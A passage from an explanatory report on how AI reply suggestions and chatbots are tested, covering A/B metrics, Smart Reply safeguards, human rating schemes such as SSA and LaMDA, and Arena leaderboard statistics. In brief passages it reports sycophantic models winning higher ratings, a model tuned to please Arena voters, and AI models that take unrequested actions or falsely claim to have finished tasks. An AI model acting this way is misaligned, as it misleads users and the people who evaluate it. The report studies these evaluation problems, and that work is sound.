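| German | −1.1% | 0.82 | +5.4% | 0.12 |

In French, users tapped less often, but each tap saved more typing. Together, these changes raised the typing saved per email that showed suggestions by only about 1% (0.965 × 1.051 = 1.014). The French gain in characters saved per tap was also barely significant, and testing three measures in five languages gave 15 chances of a false positive. The Spanish rise in usage is strong enough to remain significant after allowing for this, but the French gain is not. The Portuguese zeros look like an error, since a change of exactly zero should have a p-value of about 1.

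Ying and colleagues concluded that the shared model was generally better than the old ones or on a par with them, and Microsoft gave it to all users in the five languages. The decision makes more sense given that using one model saved around 65% of the time spent on training and improvement. But finding no significant loss is weak evidence that there was none. The Italian CTR fell by 3.6%, and given its p-value, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 13% to a rise of 6%. To show that a time-saving model is no worse, a company would have to decide beforehand how large a loss it could accept, and then run the test until it could rule out a larger one.

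### Suggested questions in Cici

Chatbots now make suggestions too, usually questions the user might want to ask next. The test is much the same as for suggested replies, although tapping a suggestion sends a message to the chatbot rather than to another person. ByteDance tested several versions of this feature in Cici for seven days, giving each 5% of traffic. Yin and colleagues published the live results alongside an offline score.

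For the offline score, a language model and then six human experts judged how many of the three suggestions in each of 100 conversations were useful. The score is the total number of useful suggestions relative to the first version's total. That version relied on written instructions alone. Later versions learned from clicks, first by imitation and then through reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make suggestions that a reward model scores highly.

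| Version | Offline score | CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 0 | 0% |
| Trained on clicked suggestions | +39 | +24.7% |
| Trained further on outputs the reward model preferred | +65 | +30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | +74 | +31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, another reward model | +78 | +31.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model that estimates its own uncertainty | +80 | +34.0% |

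Both measures rank the six versions in the same order, and their correlation, calculated from these figures, is 0.96. This is better support for an offline score than Microsoft's unpublished correlation for weighted ROUGE, though six related versions of one product are a small sample. The offline score was less good at predicting the size of a gain. A 26-point improvement, from +39 to +65, accompanied 5.7 percentage points of extra CTR lift, while the last 2 points accompanied 2.7. Yin and colleagues give no p-values or absolute click rates, so the differences among the last three versions could be due to chance.

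The headline gain of 34% also comes from a comparison with the weakest version. The best version raised CTR by about 7.5% over the version trained on clicked suggestions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of comparison for an Alibaba assistant in *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*. Their new model gained 48% over written instructions but 16.7% over the model that most users already had, which is the comparison that matters for a release. They withheld the absolute rates as commercially sensitive.

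### What taps leave out

Users may tap a suggestion because it appeals to them, even if it turns out not to be useful. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested suggested picture edits in Alibaba's Qwen app for 14 days, with millions of users in each group. Compared with the old system, a version trained on clicks raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 33.5% and the share of users who kept the edited picture by 7.5%. An earlier version without that training raised CTR by only 25.3%, but raised the share who kept the picture by 13.7%. Training on clicks had also made the system slightly more likely to suggest pointless edits, such as making a hat red when it was already red. When the team added a check for such mistakes to the training, CTR stayed almost as high and the gain in the share who kept the picture rose to 16.3%.

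With suggested replies, the most obvious omission is the time people spend reading suggestions they don't use. Kannan and colleagues considered the cost of an unused suggestion quite low, but it recurs with every message:

net time saved per message = CTR × time saved by a tap − time spent reading suggestions.

If a tap saves five seconds and CTR is 9.1%, suggestions save 0.45 seconds per message on average. A user who spends longer than that per message looking at them loses time overall, even if CTR and characters saved are both high. Users can also accept many suggestions and still be irritated. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of AI suggestions for answering email on a phone, participants composed 30% of their emails entirely from suggestions without editing them, but some complained about slow suggestions and the number of steps.

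Measuring the speed of a whole conversation avoids this problem because it includes the time spent reading. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by chat and randomly chose who would see Google's suggested replies. Making the replies available increased the number of messages per minute by 10.2%. This suggests that they save time, at least in live chat between paid strangers, although "Sounds good" counts the same as a considered answer in this measure.

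The same experiment also measured the effect on the recipient. People rated their partner as more cooperative, and felt closer to them, when the partner used more suggested replies. But people who believed their partner was using suggested replies gave worse ratings, whether or not they were right, and they were often wrong. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues found that negative suggestions made the conversation more negative in tone than Google's usual ones did. A company that only counts the sender's taps would miss all of these effects. It would also count a vague "Sounds good" as a success when the recipient has to write back to ask which day.

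## Finding suggested replies that are unsuitable

A suggested reply can be relevant and well written but still wrong for the person who would receive it. Developers first tried to prevent such replies by deciding in advance what the system could suggest and which messages would get no suggestions. To find the unsuitable replies that remained, they needed people who could judge both the situation and the wording.

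### Keeping bad replies off the list

Smart Reply's model learned from real email, so Google didn't always want to offer the replies it rated most likely. Kannan and colleagues give examples that were overfamiliar ("thanks hon!"), rude ("Leave me alone"), misspelt ("your the best!") or too casual ("yup, got it thx"). Blocking individual words would have caught swearing and some spelling mistakes, but not a rude sentence made of ordinary words. The engineers therefore built a set of responses and let the model choose only from that set.

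The researchers started with a few million of the most frequent anonymised sentences and reduced each to its grammatical core, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as the same reply. They then picked 100 common intents, such as thanking or agreeing, and labelled three to five examples of each by hand. An algorithm spread these labels to sentences that shared words and phrases with the examples, and dropped labels that fitted poorly. Repeating this on the remaining sentences uncovered up to five times as many intents. Finally, human raters checked whether the best-scoring replies for each intent belonged there.

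In that last check, as the paper describes it, raters judged whether a reply had the right meaning, not whether it was suitable to send. "lol" would pass because it means the same as "Oh that's funny!" One of the intents the engineers chose by hand was "i love you", and Fortune (2016) reported that an early version of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" in answer to almost any email. The sentence itself is fine, but it would be unsuitable in an email to an accountant, for example.

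Smart Reply's triggering model was also supposed to withhold suggestions from messages on sensitive topics. Kannan and colleagues don't explain how it recognised them. Its training labels recorded only whether the user had replied from a phone, and people do reply to news of an illness, so the labels alone would not have reliably identified sensitive messages. Google later also explicitly banned expletives, racial slurs, tragic events and the names of business rivals from its predictive text, according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him' from its new AI*, a November 2018 Reuters report published by Global News.

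A further rule corrected the model's tendency to favour acceptances. Refusals usually got low scores, perhaps because people accept more often than they refuse, or because they word refusals less directly. If the top two suggestions included an acceptance and none of the top three was a refusal, the system searched the refusals separately and put the best one in third place. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it offered "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". A similar rule added an acceptance when all the suggestions were refusals. These rules let users choose between accepting and refusing, but if people do avoid blunt refusals, they may often not want to send the refusal the system added.

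Kannan and colleagues don't report how often unsuitable suggestions reached users, how many replies the raters rejected, or how many users complained. The closest published figure is from Skype, where judges found at least one wrong reply in about 8% of sets, though many of these may have been irrelevant rather than offensive. Even a very low rate matters at Gmail's scale. If the system processed 200 million messages a day and made suggestions for 11% of them, one unsuitable set in 10,000 would mean 2,200 unsuitable sets a day.

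### Google's ban on gendered pronouns

In January 2018, before Google released Smart Compose, one of its researchers typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the system suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Chen and colleagues report that when the sentence was about a nurse, the suggestion used "her".

A test on past emails could have rewarded the system for assuming that an investor was a man. If most investors mentioned in those emails were men, "him" would have matched what users typed more often than "her". A person found the fault by noticing the assumption in an otherwise plausible sentence.

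The team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several technical fixes, but none was both free of bias and worthwhile, so they banned all gendered pronouns from suggestions. Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, told Reuters that the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would suggest something. Google told Mashable that the ban was in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018, and the company also applied it to Smart Reply's response set. The rule is crude, because it blocks "her" even when the writer has just mentioned a sister, but it is easy to implement and check.

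Google also looked for problems more systematically. According to Global News, the company used bias tests from its AI ethics team, its spam and abuse team tried to provoke embarrassing suggestions as a hacker or journalist might, and staff outside the United States looked for local cultural problems. Such searches can find faults that no metric covers, but they depend on what the testers think to try.

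### What people objected to in email suggestions

Robertson and colleagues first analysed Outlook's click logs, using 2.8 million sets of three suggestions from May and June 2019, drawn from a 5% sample of North American users of the web version. They could see the suggestions and the clicks, but not the emails. The system chose from a list based on the 20,000 most frequent replies. The suggestions it showed were shorter and more positive than the list as a whole, and the ones users clicked were slightly shorter and more positive still. Most of the added positivity therefore came from the system's selection rather than from users' choices.

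Robertson and colleagues cite a small study of Google's messaging app Allo that also found more positive suggestions than negative ones (43.8% versus 3.95%). In the Outlook data, though, how positive a reply was had little relation to how often people clicked it. Click-through rate had a correlation of 0.084 with one automatic score for positive wording, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with another.

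The researchers then interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company for about half an hour each. Participants liked suggestions for confirming arrangements, but one estimated that about half seemed impolite because they were so short. Others worried about refusals without a reason, cheerful answers to news of a death, and replies that were too direct for some cultures. Only one had noticed that the suggestions were very positive, and that person didn't mind. Interviews with 15 people at one company can't show how common these problems are, but they gave the researchers situations to test.

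For the experiments, Robertson and colleagues put together 132 pairs of emails and replies covering seven types of problem. About 84% of the replies were suggestions that a large email provider was using in April 2019, some slightly edited.

| Type of problem | Situation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally dissonant | The sender has had a good result from the doctor | "That's too bad." |
| Confusing | The sender supplies some documents | "You are very special." |
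| Impolite | The sender asks if you will be around today | "No." |
| Unprofessional | The sender asks you to resend an email | "Yup." |
| Over-positive | The sender promises attachments later | "You are fantastic!" |
| Gender-assuming | The sender is going to see a doctor | "Let me know what he says." |
| Cultural | The sender suggests a coffee | "I am down for that." |

The emails varied in their apparent sender (a coworker, supervisor, mentor, friend, sibling or parent) and in whether they had a greeting and closing. Six judges rated each version, giving 132 × 6 × 2 × 6 = 9,504 ratings from 259 judges in total. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was, and said whether they would send it unchanged. They could also rewrite it.

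The judges considered emotionally dissonant replies the least appropriate, below even impolite ones. They also considered confusing replies less appropriate than unprofessional ones. They rewrote 70% of the replies, adding words about seven times as often as they removed them. Impolite replies needed the most work, with an average of 6.9 extra words. Across all types, the judges added "thanks" or "thank you" to 16.4% of the replies they rewrote, and "sorry" to 10.9%.

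The relationship with the sender made a modest difference. Judges would have sent 35.6% of replies to a supervisor without changes, compared with 39.6% of replies to a parent. They also rated replies to supervisors least appropriate and rewrote them most often. Because the researchers tested one relationship at a time, differences between the groups of judges may explain part of this result.

A greeting and closing in the incoming email reduced the share of replies judges would send unchanged by only 0.6%, and none of the five ratings changed significantly. Robertson and colleagues report the 0.6% difference as highly significant, but their test statistic is far too large for such a small gap. A calculation from the published numbers suggests that chance alone would produce such a difference more than half the time.

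None of these percentages is a failure rate for Outlook or any other product, because the researchers deliberately chose problematic replies.

### Whether clicks reveal unsuitable replies

In an experiment by Robertson and colleagues, judges were much less willing to send dissonant, confusing or impolite replies unchanged, so a system that often suggested such replies should get fewer clicks. Robertson and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they argue that counting clicks is a poor way to measure quality because it leaves out the social context and how people experience the suggestions.

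Rare failures are much harder to detect this way. Suppose "That's great!" gets clicks 5% of the time, but one showing in 1,000 is under a message about a death, where nobody clicks on it. Replacing it in those cases with a suitable reply that also gets clicks 5% of the time would raise the overall click rate from 4.995% to 5%. By the standard sample-size formula, an A/B test would need about 300 million users per group to detect this difference reliably, so the company would almost certainly miss the problem, even though it would be obvious to anyone who read the message and the suggested reply.

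A company that looks only at clicks can also miss common faults in replies that people accept, and would have little reason to fix them. Judges generally gave gender-assuming replies good ratings and were relatively willing to send them. But when explaining their rewrites, they expressed concern about the assumed gender in more than 80 comments. Judges also toned down over-positive replies that they had rated quite well.

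Some people don't click a suggestion even when it suits them. One interviewee typed out a suggested reply by hand to keep "a little bit of autonomy". Clicks are therefore useful for finding frequent, obvious mismatches, but judging suitability requires people who can see both the message and the reply. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that crowd judges may be more sensitive to problems in an experiment than when answering their own email.

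### An outside audit of Google's suggestions

Researchers outside Google can't read its users' emails, but they can test its suggestions on emails that are already public. They usually use the Enron corpus, which according to *EmailBench* (2026) contains about 500,000 emails from 150 employees of the energy company. A US regulator released the emails while investigating Enron.

In *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) used this corpus to compare people's real replies with Google Smart Reply's suggestions for the same messages. They found that automatic replies could be made more like human ones in length, positivity and meaning, and in when they were offered. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, matched the human replies significantly better than Smart Reply did. The dataset lets other researchers run the same comparison on newer models, which is rarely possible with tests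 on private email.

But a reply that resembles a human one isn't necessarily suitable. An Enron employee may have answered rudely, and a polite suggestion would count as a poor match. Shay and colleagues warn that GPT-3's better results don't guarantee quality or safety. The emails are also more than 20 years old and come from a single company, so they are weak evidence of how people now write to friends or family.

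The test may also lack information that Smart Reply would normally use. In the 2016 version, the triggering model used whether the sender was in the user's address book and whether the user had replied to that person before. An audit based on old emails can't easily recreate this information. If Smart Reply offers suggestions for different emails than the ones Enron employees answered, the missing information may explain part of the difference.

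### Effects on the person who gets the reply

A sender may be happy with a suggestion that affects the recipient badly, or the other way round. The experiments by Hohenstein and colleagues measured effects on both people. People who tap suggestions may differ in other ways from people who type, so the researchers randomly decided who had access to suggestions and used that assignment to estimate the effect of tapping them. Recipients didn't know whether their partner had access.

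Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages in the first experiment. People seemed more cooperative when they used more of these replies, but the estimate of the effect's size is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about a sixth of the estimate to almost twice it.

People gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using suggestions, but the suspicion may not have caused the worse ratings. Someone who found their partner unhelpful may have concluded afterwards that the replies were automatic. Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22).

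In the second experiment, negative suggestions such as "No you are not" made conversations more negative. Google's suggestions had much the same effect as a set chosen to be positive, but they didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. When Hohenstein and colleagues removed the replies people had tapped from the analysis, the groups barely differed, so most of the effect came from the suggested sentences themselves. In the first experiment, however, people whose partners used more suggestions also wrote somewhat more positively in their own words.

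The participants in Hohenstein and colleagues' study were paid strangers who chatted for six or seven minutes about unfairly rejected work. Positive suggestions may well help such a conversation go smoothly, but that is little evidence of whether they suit a message to a grieving friend. The researchers also excluded six pairs who mostly tapped suggestions instead of having a real conversation, so the results don't cover the heaviest use.

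### When a language model writes the reply

One person could read a fixed set of 20,000 replies in about 56 hours, at ten seconds per reply. Deb, Zheng and colleagues (2021) say in *A Conditional Generative Matching Model for Multi-lingual Reply Suggestion* that practical systems usually choose from a fixed set because it gives better control over quality and relevance. When a model writes each reply from scratch, developers have to test samples in advance and filter new replies as the model produces them. Simple bans also become less practical, because leaving out "him" and "her" is easy in a three-word suggestion but would make many full-length emails awkward.

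A model that writes its own replies can avoid some of the problems that Robertson and colleagues found. Its replies can greet a supervisor properly or give a reason for declining an invitation, whereas a fixed list offers everybody the same short refusal. But the reason may be made up, so testers have to check whether the reply is true as well as polite.

Users now do much of the checking for unsuitable replies. *Content-Driven Local Response* describes a design that the mobile versions of Gmail and Outlook shared in 2025. The user types an instruction in a pop-up window, reads the generated draft and accepts it with a button. The window covers the incoming email, so the user has to judge from memory whether the draft answers it. The study's own design keeps the email visible and lets users respond to individual sentences, which should make it easier to notice when a draft doesn't fit the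 email.

At its developer conference in May 2025, Google presented Personal Smart Replies for Gmail, which draw on the user's own files and need only one click, with no written instruction. The Decoder objected that such a reply could make the recipient think the sender had spent minutes or even an hour looking through documents and photos. This is a commentator's concern rather than a test result, but the problem is new, because short suggestions such as "Sounds good" don't imply that the sender (or anyone) put in much effort. A reply based on personal files could also include an outdated detail or something the sender didn't want to share.

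Google's old rule against suggesting replies to sensitive messages may also need rethinking. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people received AI suggestions while replying to others seeking emotional support. Their replies were more empathetic than a control group's, especially among people who had found giving support difficult at first. But that tool was built for people who had set out to give support, whereas an email feature would first have to recognise that a message called for it. A cheerful suggestion under news of a death would still do harm.

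## Having people rate chatbot conversations

Chatbots are harder to judge than suggested replies, which a rater can judge after reading one message. A chatbot's answer that would be fine early in a conversation may, by the tenth message, repeat or contradict something said before. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of having crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) evaluate chatbots, and found that the best method depended on which chatbots were being compared.

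### What to rate, and who should rate it

Rating one answer at a time shows developers where a chatbot went wrong, but some faults appear only over a whole conversation. When Google tested the basic version of Meena, an experimental chatbot, in 2020, about a third of the live conversations contained repetition towards the end. In one of them, Meena wrote five times that it would love to go to Japan. Raters might have accepted any one of those messages on its own. A score for the whole conversation can reflect such faults, but it doesn't show which message caused them.

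Testers can have a chatbot continue a stored conversation or let raters chat with it live. Stored conversations give every chatbot the same messages, so the comparison is fair and easy to repeat, but a chatbot never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier answers. Live chats do test this, but no two are alike, and a chatbot can steer towards topics it handles well. The choice of method can reverse a result. In Google's tests, the research chatbot DialoGPT scored higher than the older Cleverbot on stored conversations (51% to 44%) but lower in live ones (48% to 56%).

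Raters can give each answer an absolute score or compare two answers side by side. Only an absolute score can show whether an answer is good enough, but people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can also call both bad. The models studied did not change over the period. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, so new voters can't explain the whole rise. However, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

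A company that compares this year's average rating with last year's could therefore mistake rising expectations for a worse product. One remedy is to have people rate some old, unchanged models at the same time. When the researchers used other models' ratings to correct for the drift, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

Crowd workers are well suited to questions that almost anyone can answer, such as whether a reply makes sense. Specialists are more likely to notice a mistake in a legal argument or in code, but they cost more. Users know best what they wanted. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams' chatbots, users scored their own conversations. But people who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so their ratings are a poor check on whether the chatbot is right.

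### Meena: sensible and specific answers

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes how Google rated its chatbot Meena. Crowd workers first decided whether a response made sense in context. They were told to answer no if anything seemed off, whether it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the response made sense, they then decided whether it was specific to the context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other messages. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. A response that didn't make sense automatically counted as not specific.

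The overall score is the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA):

SSA = (% of responses that are sensible + % of responses that are specific) / 2.

The second question stops a dull chatbot from scoring well. The researchers showed this with a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its responses sensible, more than DialoGPT's 62%. But none were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

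For the stored test, Google collected 1,477 conversation openings of one to three messages, and five crowd workers labelled each response. For the live test, most of the chatbots had about 100 conversations each with people, usually 14 to 28 messages long. People talking to each other scored 86% in the live test, compared with 79% for the full version of Meena, 56% for both Cleverbot and Mitsuku, and 48% for DialoGPT.

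XiaoIce scored just 31% on SSA. The comparison was unfair because most of the volunteers shared one account, which disrupted the profile XiaoIce builds of each user. They had also probably used a limited version. The volunteers reported that XiaoIce showed empathy and personality, which neither SSA question covers, so SSA is a poor measure of a companion chatbot.

Adiwardana and colleagues also compared SSA with perplexity, which needs no raters. Across versions of Meena, a straight-line relation with perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in the live test (R² = 0.93) and 94% in the stored test. Perplexity was a good way to choose between these versions, but they were all similar models trained on the same data. It also did not reflect a large improvement in SSA, from 72% to 79%, which the engineers achieved without retraining the model by changing how Meena picked its responses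 and by blocking repetition.

Raters often disagreed about individual responses. Agreement was 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.42 and 0.30. Average scores were much steadier. When Google repeated the live test seven times on one version of Meena, the standard deviation of its SSA was 1 percentage point. Averaging removes random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference that most raters share.

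### LaMDA: safety and sources

Two years later, Google added more ratings for LaMDA, a family of models for conversation. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain in *LaMDA* that the first two ratings were no longer enough because a reply can be sensible and specific but not much use, such as "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" when someone asks how to throw a ball. They therefore added interestingness and defined quality as the average of the three scores. They measured safety and groundedness, which is whether sources support the chatbot's claims, separately.

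| Rating | What raters decided | When a response passed | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Is it sensible, specific and interesting? | At least 3 of 5 raters said yes, counted separately for each question | The 1,477 openings from Meena's test |
| Safety | Does it violate any safety objective? | At least 2 of 3 raters said no for every objective | 1,458 turns from conversations meant to provoke unsafe answers |
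| Groundedness | Does it make a factual claim, and does a known source support it? | A majority of 3 raters found support | 784 turns on a variety of topics |

The last row produces two measures:

groundedness = responses with supported claims ÷ responses with claims about the outside world

informativeness = responses with supported claims ÷ all responses.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses, 40 of which make factual claims, and raters find support for 30 of those. Its groundedness is 75% (30 of 40) and its informativeness is 30% (30 of 100). If another version makes claims in only 20 of its 100 responses and raters find support for 18, groundedness rises to 90% but informativeness falls to 18%. Judged on groundedness alone, the second version would score better because it avoids making factual claims.

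Raters judged LaMDA's responses sensible 92.3% of the time, but they found support for 73.2% of the responses that made factual claims, a measure called groundedness. A supported claim can still be false, since the source may be wrong.

Google also tested LaMDA in particular roles. When it played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain, raters judged 91% of its messages in character but only 65% helpful.

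LaMDA scored higher than crowd workers on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the workers are a weak baseline because they had little incentive to write interesting replies. Google also used the same kind of ratings to train the part of LaMDA that selected its responses. The scores therefore show how well LaMDA met these criteria, which didn't cover harms that develop over time, such as dependence on the chatbot.

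Side-by-side comparisons have largely replaced the quality questions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) describes them as central to modern evaluation. One likely reason is that nearly all answers from good models now make sense, so asking whether they do no longer separates those models. Safety and factual support remain separate questions, though developers now often use LLM judges to assess them. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has also added a ranking for problems that a general preference vote can miss. It covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

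### Public voting on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a message, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence the result. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote doesn't count towards the ranking if the visitor knew the names when casting it.

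Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Ignoring ties, the predicted result for two models is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400)).

If A's rating is 50 points higher, the formula gives A a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^−0.125), or 57%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and 150 points gives 70%. Developers use the same formula, on a different scale, for reward models. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the win rates.

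A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Unlike a simple average of win rates, these ratings account for the strength of each opponent. They can also be used to compare models that were never paired with each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, A should beat C 70% of the time. Real preferences may be less consistent, for instance if one model is best at code and another at jokes.

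The highest-ranked chatbots now have very close scores. In the first week of September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points (±5) and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 (±4). A two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. All ten top models had at least 1492 points, so the model in tenth place should beat the leader about 48% of the time.

### How many comparisons are enough

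A company that compares a new version with the current one has to allow for chance. If the new version wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a chatbot wins 52.5% of 1,000 comparisons with another chatbot. The 95% confidence interval is 52.5% ± 3.1 percentage points, or about 49% to 56%. It includes 50%, so the test doesn't show a difference between the two.

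It doesn't show that the versions are equally good either. If the true win rate were 52.5%, a test with 1,000 comparisons would miss the difference about two times out of three. For a test that would detect it nine times out of ten, Lee gives the formula

n ≈ 2.63 / d²,

where d is the difference between the true win rate and 50%. A true win rate of 52.5% requires about 4,200 comparisons, while 57% requires only about 540. These numbers are minimums, because repeated votes by the same person aren't independent.

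Lee found that 17.6% of the Arena pairs with at least 200 votes had a win rate within 10 percentage points of 50%, and estimated that such pairs need 500 votes or more. Testing on a smaller, carefully chosen set of prompts can make differences easier to detect, but it covers less of what users ask.

A few votes can also decide which model comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes (0.003% of the total) from a set of Arena data swapped the top two models. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a much weaker one. Losses like these affect a Bradley-Terry rating the most, because the ratings gave them a low probability.

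### The dispute over private testing

Developers also submit unreleased models to Arena, where the models appear under codenames, and compare the results. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site normally collects at least 1,000 votes, gives the developer the results privately and removes the model. Developers may test several versions before deciding which one to release.

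Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that letting developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score distorted the public ranking. They examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions leading up to its Llama 4 release. The best score from many tests is likely to be partly luck. By a rough calculation, if a company tested 27 identical versions with 1,000 votes each, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

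To test this on the site itself, the researchers submitted the same model twice. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers disclose in the paper that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

The paper also estimates that Google's models had received 19.2% of the Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received only 29.7% between them. It also criticizes the site for having stopped showing 205 models without notice, when its official list of retired models had only 47 entries.

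*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the operators of the site then called LMArena, points out that the two ratings for the identical model had overlapping margins of error. It is right that a 17-point gap is well within chance, but this doesn't answer the criticism that a developer can choose the luckier score.

The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena also said that all developers could test several versions, under a policy public since March 2024, and that open models had 40.9% of the data. The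 paper's own total is close to this, at 38.6%, if fully open-source models are counted together with those that only have downloadable weights.

New votes can correct for luck, but they can't correct for a model being designed to please voters. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would have confirmed that people liked this version, but would not have shown how they would rate the one that developers could download.

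Arena has since tightened its rules. It marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, and keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a model's score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. Singh and colleagues had also recommended that Arena publish every private result, which it still doesn't do.

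The site also sells detailed analyses of its users' votes to the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. That income gives outsiders a good reason to want the private results, though it doesn't show that payment affects the ranking.

### What sways raters

Even with enough votes, raters may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its content. Arena tries to separate these effects by adding differences in style to its model:

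log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + Σ (weight × difference in style).

The log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that A wins. The style features include the length of the answer and its use of headings, bold text and lists. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, length had a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative tone.

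When LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, first adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjustment can go too far, since a longer answer may be better because it explains more. Arena acknowledges the same problem with adjusting for tone, which may correlate with answer quality.

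Raters can also overlook errors in a well-presented answer. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring factual accuracy separately from other qualities made LLM judges more accurate but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. A separate accuracy score doesn't help much if the rater can't tell that a fact is wrong. LaMDA's groundedness test partly avoided this problem by asking whether a known source supported the claim.

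Flattery is harder to correct for, because the rater may sincerely prefer it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports a live-chat experiment in which people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses 0.38 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.51 points higher, but their willingness to repair the conflict 0.51 points lower.

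Some disagreement between raters reflects real differences in what people want, rather than carelessness. Nie and colleagues tested how far raters agreed about Meta's character chatbots, but agreement within one group of raters can't show whether other groups would agree. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited from 22 demographic groups, chatted with 28 models. Raters' preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic studied, and some models' ranks changed substantially between age groups. LaMDA's crowd workers included too many people aged 25 to 34 to represent its likely users, so its ratings may have reflected that group's tastes. A company with a similar pool of raters could release an update that the raters prefer but many older users like less.

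## Scoring chatbot answers automatically

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every candidate version of a chatbot, so developers use software for much of the scoring. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE have some use for suggested replies but work poorly for open conversation. Many developers now use LLM judges instead. The reliability of the results depends on how often the judge makes mistakes and which conversations it grades.

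### Why word overlap fails for conversation

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic scores with human ratings of the same answers. The study used 20 openings from Twitter conversations and 20 from technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each opening had five answers: three from models, one from a person, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers rated how reasonable each answer was from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the answers matched the volunteers' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

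| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (shared words and word pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
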